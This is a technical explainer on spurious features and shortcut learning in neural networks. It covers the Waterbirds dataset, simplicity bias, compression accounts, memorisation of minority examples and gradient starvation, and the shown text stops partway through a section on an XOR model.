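# Spurious features and representation collapse in vision and language models trained on biased data

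## What is a spurious feature, and how does biased data create one?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but doesn't predict it reliably where the model is later used. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that appeared to do sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst traced the correct answers to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head at the right tap. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when blinders blocked his view. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

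Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name Clever Hans. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) apply it to models whose good test scores depend on a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates it with taking a shortcut. Shortcut learning, the more common term, means relying on a spurious feature because it is enough to do well on the training data. The core feature is the property that determines the label in the intended task (for Hans, the sum itself).

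### Labels, loss and layers

Most research on the problem concerns classification, in which a model receives an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, and outputs a label from a fixed list. A feature is anything about the input that could help to predict the label, such as the shape of a beak, the colour of the sky or the word "never". The training set is a collection of inputs with their correct labels.

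Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. With two labels the bookkeeping is simple. Code one label as +1 and the other as −1, and let the model output a single number, its score, whose sign is its answer. Multiply the score by the correct label and the result is the margin: positive when the model is right, negative when it is wrong, and larger in size the more strongly the model favours its answer. A standard loss for one example is then

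loss = log(1 + e^(−margin)).

An example on the decision boundary, with a margin of zero, has a loss of about 0.69. A margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a margin of −3 gives about 3.05. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, while increasing the margin on an example that the model already classifies correctly by a large margin reduces it very little.

Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each adjustable number in the model (a weight), it computes whether increasing or decreasing it slightly would reduce the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the better direction and repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. Standard training, called "empirical risk minimisation" in the papers, uses this procedure to lower the average loss over the training set. The model can therefore learn any feature that lowers the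 average loss, whether or not its designers intended it to use that feature.

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The numbers just before the output are the network's representation of the input. ResNet-18, a common image network, represents a photograph as 512 numbers. The final layer just multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. If a network ignores the bird in a picture, its outputs alone don't show why. The representation might contain hardly any trace of the bird, in the extreme case because it has collapsed into a few directions, or it might represent the bird well while the final layer gives this information little weight.

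### Waterbirds, a dataset with a known bias

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which one can count exactly how often a spurious feature predicts the label. They took photographs from an existing collection of bird images, labelled the seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, puffins, mallards and so on) as waterbirds and the rest as landbirds, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. The water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

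This gives four groups. *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) lists their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Does the background agree with the label? | Correct under a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Yes (majority) | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | No (minority) | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | No (minority) | 0 |
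| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Yes (majority) | 1,057 |
| All | 4,795 | | 4,555 |

(Anyone who goes back to the literature should know that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the same four numbers with the bird types swapped. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, put the 56 images with waterbirds on land.)

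Examples whose spurious feature agrees with their label form the majority groups, and the rest form the minority groups. The minority share is the fraction of training examples in the minority groups, here 240 of 4,795, or 5.0%. A lower minority share means a stronger spurious correlation.

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, an average accuracy of 95.0%. But it gets every minority image wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, is zero.

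A hypothetical rule that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group would have a worst-group accuracy of 90%, but its average accuracy would be five points lower than the background rule's. Average loss can also hide failures on small groups, because it weights each group by its size. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Networks trained on Waterbirds do better than the background rule on the minority groups, but still far worse than they do on the majority groups.

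Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set, so that half the landbirds and half the waterbirds appear on land and the rest on water. This creates a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later given. On the balanced images, the background rule is right half the time, which is no better than chance. However, when Sagawa and colleagues report average test accuracy, they weight the four groups by their shares of the skewed training set, and under that weighting the background rule scores 95.0%. A high average on Waterbirds is therefore very weak evidence that a model can recognise a bird.

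They balanced the validation set too (the held-out images used to choose between versions of a model). They acknowledge that this setup is easier than the usual one, where the validation set would be a random sample of the same skewed data.

### Where the bias comes from

Waterbirds is skewed on purpose. Real datasets usually end up skewed without anyone intending it, and the skew can enter at several points.

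Biased data can create a spurious feature through sampling, the choice of which pieces of the world get into the data. Cows mostly stand on grass, so photographs of cows mostly show grass, and grass becomes a good predictor of the label "cow". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe networks that recognise cows in pasture but miss a cow on a beach. This bias doesn't require a mistake in data collection, and collecting more data in the same way would mostly add more grass. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that even very large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

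Annotators add their own regularities when they write examples. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote much of the training material, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. As a result, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly predict the label "contradiction". In MultiNLI, a widely used dataset for the task, Sagawa and colleagues counted only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples (0.7%) in which the second sentence contains one of these words and follows from the first. A model could label most contradictions of this kind correctly without comparing the two sentences.

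Curation, the gathering and packaging of a dataset, can also introduce spurious features. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, a well-known image recognition competition, collected their pictures automatically from Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the horse photographs often carried a copyright watermark, which neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the watermark on about a fifth of the horse images and found that one high-scoring classifier depended on it. When they pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

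Chance can also create a spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that an irrelevant attribute may correlate with the label by chance in a limited sample, and a model cannot distinguish this coincidence from a real pattern from that sample alone.

### Spurious for which task, and where?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, because it arose by coincidence or because a third variable drives both of the others. This definition is a poor guide to which correlations a predictive model should use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon drives both the range of the tide and the peak brightness of the night, and neither causes the other, but someone could predict the tide reasonably well from the brightness.

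Machine-learning researchers mostly don't use "spurious" in a causal sense. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) characterised spuriousness in causal terms. The most common test, used in 44% of the papers, was whether a correlation carries over to new data. Other tests were whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether it does harm (28%), and whether a human would use it (18%). Many papers combined these tests, though they can give conflicting results. A faint pixel pattern that no person could see, but that stayed predictive on all new data, would fail the human test and pass the one about new data.

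Waterbirds shows why the definition of a spurious feature has to specify the data on which the model is used. In the training set, 85% of images with a water background show a waterbird and 98% of those with a land background show a landbird, so the background helps predict the bird. It no longer does in the balanced test set, which has the same kinds of scene but changes how often each bird appears in front of them. It is therefore a little misleading for Ye and colleagues to define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. If that were true of the training data, a model would gain nothing by using the attribute, so the definition only makes sense for some other set of data.

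Where a correlation does hold, ignoring it can make a classifier less accurate. Some species are nearly impossible to tell apart in a photograph. *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2019) gives the example of two toads, and reports that combining an image classifier with an estimate of which species live where the photograph was taken significantly improves its accuracy. In *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping*, Cole, Van Horn and colleagues (2023) built such estimates for 47,375 species from 35.5 million sightings. One use they tested was helping image classifiers. Similarly, the lake behind a bird is useful evidence for a birdwatcher's phone app, but not in a zoo or in images made by pasting cut-out birds onto random scenes.

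*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that a model that uses only stable features, such as shape, is safe in a new setting but less accurate than it could be. It would perform substantially better if it could adjust its use of unstable features to suit each new setting. The paper proves that this is possible without labels from the new setting, under certain conditions and given enough unlabelled data.

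Requiring a good feature to hold everywhere would also make every feature spurious, because, as Bell and Wang observe, some conceivable dataset breaks any given correlation. Somebody has to decide which changes count. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) restricts the term to correlations that fail under "natural" shifts, and gives a stop sign with chipped edges as an example of a natural change and a green stop sign as an unnatural one. That distinction seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about the conditions in which the model will be used, and the training set alone can't settle that.

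Whether a feature is spurious depends as much on the task as on the setting. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has a label for the tench, a freshwater fish, and most of the pictures under that label show an angler holding one up. The 1,000 labels include "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", as Bell and Wang note, so the angler is spurious for this task and only the fish is supposed to count. For software that sorts holiday photos, the angler would be the main subject.

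Training data often doesn't show which feature the designers intended a model to use. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could separate them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on the training images and on new images of the same sort. A simple network trained on this data learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons could appear anywhere.

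In Waterbirds, 240 training images contradict the rule that the background predicts the label, but they don't force a network to rely on the bird. A network with enough capacity can classify the other images by background, memorise the 240 exceptions, and reach perfect training accuracy.

Two models trained on the same photographs can also learn different features. On PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the classifier that depended on the copyright tag with a deep network pretrained on other images. Both scored very well on horses, but the deep network relied on the horse and rider, and its output barely changed when the researchers cut the tag out of the picture.

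## What makes a network prefer one predictive feature over another?

When several features predict the label, which one a network relies on depends on both how accurate each feature is and how easily the network can extract it from the input. A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one would lead to fewer mistakes.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. The background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 95% and is probably also highly available, since it fills most of the picture. Waterbirds alone therefore can't show which property matters more.

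Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could vary a feature's predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature. Each number tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other, and its predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. The researchers fixed the core feature's predictivity at 90% and varied the spurious feature's between 50% and 90%. They then multiplied each number by a constant, spread it across 100 input values in its own random pattern, and gave the network the sum of the two patterns. A larger constant makes a feature more available but adds no information, because a network could undo the multiplication with a smaller weight.

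It can be optimal to use the spurious feature to some extent here, because it carries information that the core feature lacks. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. Their measure, shortcut bias, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the network relies on the spurious feature more than the optimal classifier does.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the one with the larger constant. They favoured a feature with a large enough constant even when it was less predictive than the other. For example, a spurious feature that was 85% predictive still biased the networks when its constant was 64 times the core feature's. One network illustrated in the paper had a bias of 0.53.

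The bias grew with the number of layers. It also depended on the nonlinear step that most networks apply between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, and these linear networks showed little bias. A single intermediate ("hidden") layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias.

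Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically, for very wide networks with one hidden layer and with the help of several approximations. A linear network turns out to be equally sensitive to both features whatever their constants. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

constant × distance of the feature's class averages from zero.

The distance increases with predictivity. It is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the network would prefer the less predictive feature if that feature's constant were about 24% larger. The exact threshold depends on the approximations, but the result suggests that a small advantage in predictivity is easy to outweigh.

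In images, an object's size can serve as the constant. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was one of the two features. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

They found a similar pattern on Waterbirds images that they had resampled so that the bird was 99% predictive. As they raised the background's predictivity, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour. None of these changes affects how often the background agrees with the label, so predictivity can't explain their effect.

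### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to use because the rule that connects it to the label is complicated. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly discussed it as a benefit, since it helps explain why networks that could memorise their training data still do well on new examples. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can make a network ignore every feature but the simplest.

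One way to measure a feature's simplicity is to count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. Suppose the feature is a single number. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one cut separates them. If the labels alternate across five bands, a classifier needs four cuts, and with seven bands it needs six.

To test the idea on images, Shah and colleagues built MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class pair a zero with a car, and images in the other pair a one with a truck. Either half is therefore enough to determine the label, but the photograph is harder to use in practice, since GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% accuracy on the car-or-truck task alone.

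In a shuffling test on the trained networks, the researchers then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that half no longer predicted the label. They measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes using AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC is 1.00 if every image of one class scores higher than every image of the other, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the label and the classes are equally common.

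Shuffling the digits reduced AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54, while shuffling the photographs left it at 1.00. This held for all four architectures tested (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and for two other pairings of digits and objects. Shuffling the photographs also barely changed the scores, so a network would be about as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above a car. The test examines only outputs, but a later spectral reanalysis looked for traces of the object inside such networks.

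Shah and colleagues tried a wider range of training choices, but only on synthetic data with one simple feature and many complex ones. They used fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for the fully connected ones they varied:

- the optimiser (plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp)
- the nonlinear step (ReLU, two variants of it, and tanh)
- the regularisation (dropout, which switches off random units during training, and L2, which penalises large weights)
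- the scale of the initial random weights, from a tenth of the usual size to ten times it.

None of this made the networks use the complex features. Having 249 complex features and only one simple one didn't help either. Starting from a network that already relied on complex features helped somewhat, but even that network began to use the simple one during further training.

Shah and colleagues showed that networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex features are more accurate. They made the simple feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so that the best rule based on it would be right 95% of the time, and kept 49 complex features that were each right every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature reached about 100%. A search over 180 combinations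 of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't close the gap. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so this failure doesn't require a distribution shift.

It is less clear how far the result extends to natural images. A digit pasted above a photograph is an unusually clean shortcut, while real objects have many partly predictive features of intermediate difficulty. Hermann and colleagues' Waterbirds networks, for instance, gradually shifted between relying on the bird and relying on the background as the researchers changed the images.

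### What counts as simple?

Researchers use the word "simple" in several ways. The narrowest definition is linearity, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to use the feature. Counting the straight pieces in the decision boundary extends this to a scale, but misses some of what makes a feature easy. Both features in Hermann and colleagues' main experiments were linear, so each needed only one piece, but the networks relied more on the one multiplied by the larger constant. Counting is also impractical for photographs. Shah and colleagues didn't count the pieces in a boundary between cars and trucks, and treated the digit as the simple feature by analogy with their synthetic data.

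Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define a network as having simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions would also support an accurate classifier. They tested this on Waterbirds by training a small network on the 2,048 numbers with which a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50 represents each image. The network's accuracy was 91.9%, and it was still 91.5% when they kept three directions and replaced everything else with values from another image. A second network trained without those three directions was also fairly accurate. The definition works for any dataset, but it describes a trained network and doesn't predict which feature the network will rely on.

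A third approach is to call a feature simple if a network learns it quickly. This definition works for photographs as well as for synthetic data, but it makes the claim that networks learn simple features first nearly circular. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the learning time in one setting and use it to predict what happens in another.

Other researchers describe the order in which a network learns. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) compare two lines of this work. One finds that networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and later more complex statistics. The other finds that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The first concerns the statistics of the data and the second the shape of the learned function, and Biderman and colleagues conclude that neither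 is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They suggest that both might come from a bias towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, but leave the question open.

There is no agreed definition, mainly because the candidates measure different things: a decision boundary, a trained network, a dataset or a training run. Morwani and colleagues point to a more basic obstacle, that "feature" has no rigorous definition either. Researchers built the two features in MNIST-CIFAR themselves, but in an ordinary photograph somebody has to decide where one feature ends and another begins.

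### Simplicity as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put simplicity and accuracy on a common scale. They start from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest description of it. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to recover them exactly. The total length is

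total bits = bits for the rule + number of examples × average bits per label, given the rule.

If the rule assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. Good predictions are therefore cheap to correct.

As an invented example, suppose a rule based on the background takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time. If it assigns a probability of 90% to each of its answers, a correct answer costs 0.152 bits and a wrong one 3.32 bits, for an average of 0.469 bits per example. A rule based on the shape of the bird takes 500 bits and is right 99% of the time, which brings the average down to 0.081 bits. The totals compare as follows:

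| Number of examples | Background rule (bits) | Shape rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 508 |
| 1,000 | 479 | 581 |
| 1,260 | 601 | 602 |
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 1,308 |

The shape rule takes 490 more bits to describe but saves 0.388 bits per example, so it becomes the shorter option after about 1,260 examples. With fewer than about 19 examples, the shortest option is to use no rule and send each label using one bit, which amounts to memorising the data.

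Marty and colleagues hypothesise that networks trained in the standard way behave roughly like this. To test this, they measured how many bits each rule requires. They trained networks on increasingly large samples in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels of new examples using the networks' predictions before the networks had fully learned the feature. A feature that takes few examples to learn therefore requires few bits. They measured each feature alone and then predicted which one a network would use when several were present, so their account isn't circular in the way described above.

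The networks were trained to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. In the first experiment, a digit's shape always predicted the correct label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, while those trained on larger samples relied on shape. This fits the common expectation that more data helps a model stop relying on a shortcut.

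In the second experiment, more data had the opposite effect. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless, because the images came in equal numbers from two sources with opposite colour codes. But each image also had a watermark, a strip of pixels along its edge, that indicated its source. A network that learned all 100 watermark patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. At intermediate sample sizes the networks relied on shape, but with enough data they switched to the watermarks. Combining watermarks with colour is more accurate than using shape on data from the same two sources, but it would fail on images from a new source with different watermarks.

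The experiments suggest that a network may rely on the dependable feature only within a certain range of dataset sizes. With too little data it uses a simple shortcut or memorises examples, and with a lot of data it can come to rely on a complex cue that works only in the training environment. The limits of the range depend on the features. Making the colour noisier caused the network to switch to shape with less data, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape. Across these variations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

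That is a very good fit, but it covers only small networks with two hidden layers and images 32 pixels wide. The theory also assumes that a model uses one set of features or another, so it predicts sudden switches, but the real networks moved gradually from one feature to the next.

Shah and colleagues' noisy simple feature would be a harder test of the compression account. It left the labels of a tenth of the 40,000 training examples undetermined, and encoding those labels at one bit each takes about 4,000 bits. An ideal compressor would therefore have switched to a complex feature unless that feature took more than 4,000 bits to learn. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how many bits it took, so their result could fit the compression account or could show that gradient descent falls short of ideal compression. One possible reason for a shortfall is gradient starvation, in which a feature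 that already classifies most examples leaves little learning signal for other features.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Model size matters too, because a large network can memorise the exceptions to a spurious feature. A model is overparameterised when it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. Greater size usually improves average accuracy, but *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that it can reduce worst-group accuracy.

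Standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every model size, so the main experiments used reweighting, which weights the loss on each example so that every group counts equally, however small. One dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair colours, and the spurious feature was gender. The smallest network had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit all the training data fell below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher.

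One experiment on Waterbirds varied the size of a simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's representation. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% for a fairly small classifier and reached at most 57.6% for those large enough to fit every training image. The large classifiers labeled all the minority training images correctly but often mislabeled new minority images.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 minority images. A model that relies on the bird and gets 90% of images right, like the hypothetical rule described earlier, would have to memorise about 480. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorisation, even though the background is useless for the minority groups. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't change this, because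 both numbers would grow in proportion. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and under reweighting these exceptions contribute so much to the loss that the model has to find a feature that works for them too.

Sagawa and colleagues made the argument precise for a linear model with extra noise inputs, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Among the solutions that fit the training data, training leads to the one with the smallest weights, and each memorised example requires additional weight. They proved that a large enough model of this type misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a model without the noise inputs can misclassify less than a quarter. The proof requires a minority share below about 0.05%, a hundredth of the share in Waterbirds, so it demonstrates the mechanism in an extreme case.

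In their simulations under milder conditions, with a minority share of 10% and a spurious feature much less noisy than the core feature, larger models again did worse on the minority groups. The harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. On CelebA and Waterbirds, after the researchers discarded majority examples to balance the groups, larger models did better than smaller ones on the worst group. This is what one would expect if the number of exceptions drives the choice of feature.

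*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examines where a network stores memorised examples. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, then set up to three of its channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) to zero. They chose the channels with the largest weights or the strongest influence on the loss. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the channels stored information about particular training images.

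The evidence is suggestive, but a change of 12 points amounts to only 22 images, even in the larger of the two minority groups. The network had also memorised only part of these groups. Its training accuracy was 47.83% for landbirds on water and 69.64% for waterbirds on land, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' large models fitted every example.

You et al. also fine-tuned the network so that its representation would change little when they removed such channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points on Waterbirds and by 10.77 points on CelebA. They take this as evidence that memorisation causes the poor performance on minority groups. However, their procedure also puts more emphasis on examples that are difficult for the network. Many of these are likely to be minority examples, so the added emphasis could improve worst-group accuracy even if memorisation in a few channels played no part.

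## Why does learning the first feature hold back the others?

The main reason is gradient starvation. Once one feature classifies most training examples correctly, little learning signal is left for the others, even if they are more reliable. This effect can be temporary or last indefinitely, depending mainly on how many training examples contradict the first feature and whether the network can memorise them.

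### How examples lose their influence

Each step of gradient descent adds up contributions from individual examples. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), an example contributes in proportion to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^margin),

which is how fast its loss falls as its margin rises.

| Margin | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

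An example that the network misclassifies with a margin of −4 has about 55 times the influence of one it gets right with a margin of 4.

In Waterbirds, 4,555 training images have a background that agrees with the label and 240 don't. Before training, every margin is close to zero, so every image has a weight of about 0.5. Now suppose that a network learns the background and nothing else. It then has some margin m on every majority image and −m on every minority image. The majority images push m up, the minority images push it down, and the two balance at

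m = log((1 − s) / s),

where s is the minority share. For Waterbirds this is 2.94. At that point each majority image has a weight of 0.05 and each minority image a weight of 0.95, which adds up to 228 for either group.

The bird's shape agrees with the label in both groups, so for this feature the two totals add instead of cancelling. Their sum is 456, down from about 2,398 before training. Learning the background has removed 81% of the signal for the bird's shape, and half of what remains comes from the 240 minority images.

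Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) derive the general version of this result in *Complexity Matters*. They assume that one part of the network has fully learned the spurious feature and that the rest has learned nothing yet. The gradient for the core feature is then 4s(1 − s) times what it would be without the spurious correlation, where s is the minority share. This factor is 64% at a minority share of 20%, 36% at 10% and 4% at 1%.

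Similar arithmetic shows why a spurious feature has to be easier than the core feature to get ahead in the first place. At the start all the weights are equal, and the minority images cancel part of the majority's push towards the background. The background gets 1 − 2s of the full push, or 90% in Waterbirds, while the bird gets all of it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of this form for a simplified, linearised network. The network initially learns the spurious feature faster if

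strength of the spurious feature × (1 − 2s) > strength of the core feature.

When the minority share is 5%, the spurious feature only needs to be about 11% stronger. Strength plays roughly the same role here as availability in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

### Gradient starvation, formally

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term gradient starvation. They considered two cues that occur only in one class. The first appears in every example of that class and the second in just a fraction f of them. The second cue is rare but never misleading. They proved that, when training reaches a confidence of p on every example of the class, the network's confidence on an example with only the rare cue is at most

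1 / (1 + e^(−f × log(p / (1 − p)))).

The network can only learn the rare cue from examples that also contain the common one, and those examples contribute less to the gradient as the network learns the common cue. If the rare cue appears in 10% of the examples and training stops at a confidence of 99.99%, the network can reach at most 72% confidence from the rare cue alone. If the cue appears in 1%, the limit is 52%, which is barely better than guessing.

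They also tried this on photographs, brightening every picture of a dog, darkening every picture of a cat, and training a standard deep network on the result. The network classified all the modified test images correctly but only 43.2% of the untouched ones. The animals' shapes were still in the training images, but the network evidently relied on brightness, which predicted the label perfectly during training.

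Starvation can occur even when both cues are equally common, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that every example contains cues A and B with equal strength, and that training minimises the average logistic loss plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights. Each cue then contributes 1.06 to the margin. Tripling the strength of A while leaving B unchanged raises A's contribution to 3.02 and lowers B's to 0.34.

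Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define starvation as an effect of this kind. Their definition takes four steps:

1. Linearise the network. If a network is extremely wide, its outputs stay close to a linear function of its weights throughout training. A fixed table can therefore record how much each example's margin changes when each weight changes.
2. Split this table into independent directions with a singular value decomposition. Each direction is a particular combination of weights, which they call a feature. The decomposition also gives its strength and how much of it each example contains.
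3. Measure the network's response to a feature by adding up the margins of all examples, each multiplied by the amount of the feature in that example.
4. Train until the loss, including a weight decay penalty on large weights, reaches its minimum. Feature i starves feature j if increasing the strength of i lowers the final response to j.

In symbols, the last condition is dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0, where z_j* is the final response to feature j and s_i is the strength of feature i. At the minimum, the response has a simple form:

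z_j* = (s_j² / weight decay) × sum over examples of (amount of j × weight of the example).

The weight of an example is again 1/(1 + e^margin). Strengthening feature i raises the margins of the examples that contain it, which lowers their weights. If the same examples also contain feature j, the sum for j tends to shrink.

The main theorem covers two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly, so that each example contains mostly one feature and a little of the other. Strengthening the stronger feature lowers the final response to the weaker one, but would have no effect if the features didn't overlap. The derivation assumes a linearised network, two classes, and weight decay that is small compared with the strengths of the features. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to each pair when there are more features, but they don't prove it.

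Features here are directions in weight space, so they don't have to correspond to anything like a beak or a background. For instance, the decomposition would merge cues A and B in the invented example into one feature because they always occur together.

The effect also depends on the loss. With squared error, which penalises the squared difference between the output and a target, a linearised network learns each direction independently. This matters for *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), which applies the term gradient starvation to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It approximates the loss near a minimum by a quadratic function that is much steeper in the directions that carry syntax than in those that carry meaning, so the network learns syntax much faster. But under this approximation, learning the steep directions doesn't reduce the gradient along the others. The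 argument gives a reason why meaning would come later, but it doesn't show that learning syntax holds it back.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with points in a plane that form two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units has to separate the classes. In one version of the data, no straight line can do this, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, a slight shift opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network separates them along the horizontal axis and ignores the vertical one. Its training loss is almost zero and its predictions are very confident, but its boundary runs close to many of the points.

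Making the task slightly easier therefore led to a more fragile solution. The researchers restored the curved boundary by adding a penalty on large outputs, which they derived from their theory. It was not restored by longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training), the Adam optimiser, a different architecture or a different coordinate system.

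Both papers point out that starvation, like simplicity bias, can help, because ignoring the weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if the strongest ones remain reliable on new data.

### A proof for a network that forms its own features

A linearised network can change how much it relies on the features it starts with, but it can't form new ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that can form new features.

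Each input in their model is a list of d entries, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. This function, called XOR ("exclusive or"), is the core feature. Neither entry alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction s of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

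The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training adjusts both layers of weights. Every training step uses a fresh batch of examples, so memorising the exceptions wouldn't help. Each hidden unit has one incoming weight per input entry and one outgoing weight, all small and random at the start. The proof tracks each unit's spurious weight (its incoming weight for the third entry) and its core weight (the combination of its first two incoming weights that helps compute XOR).

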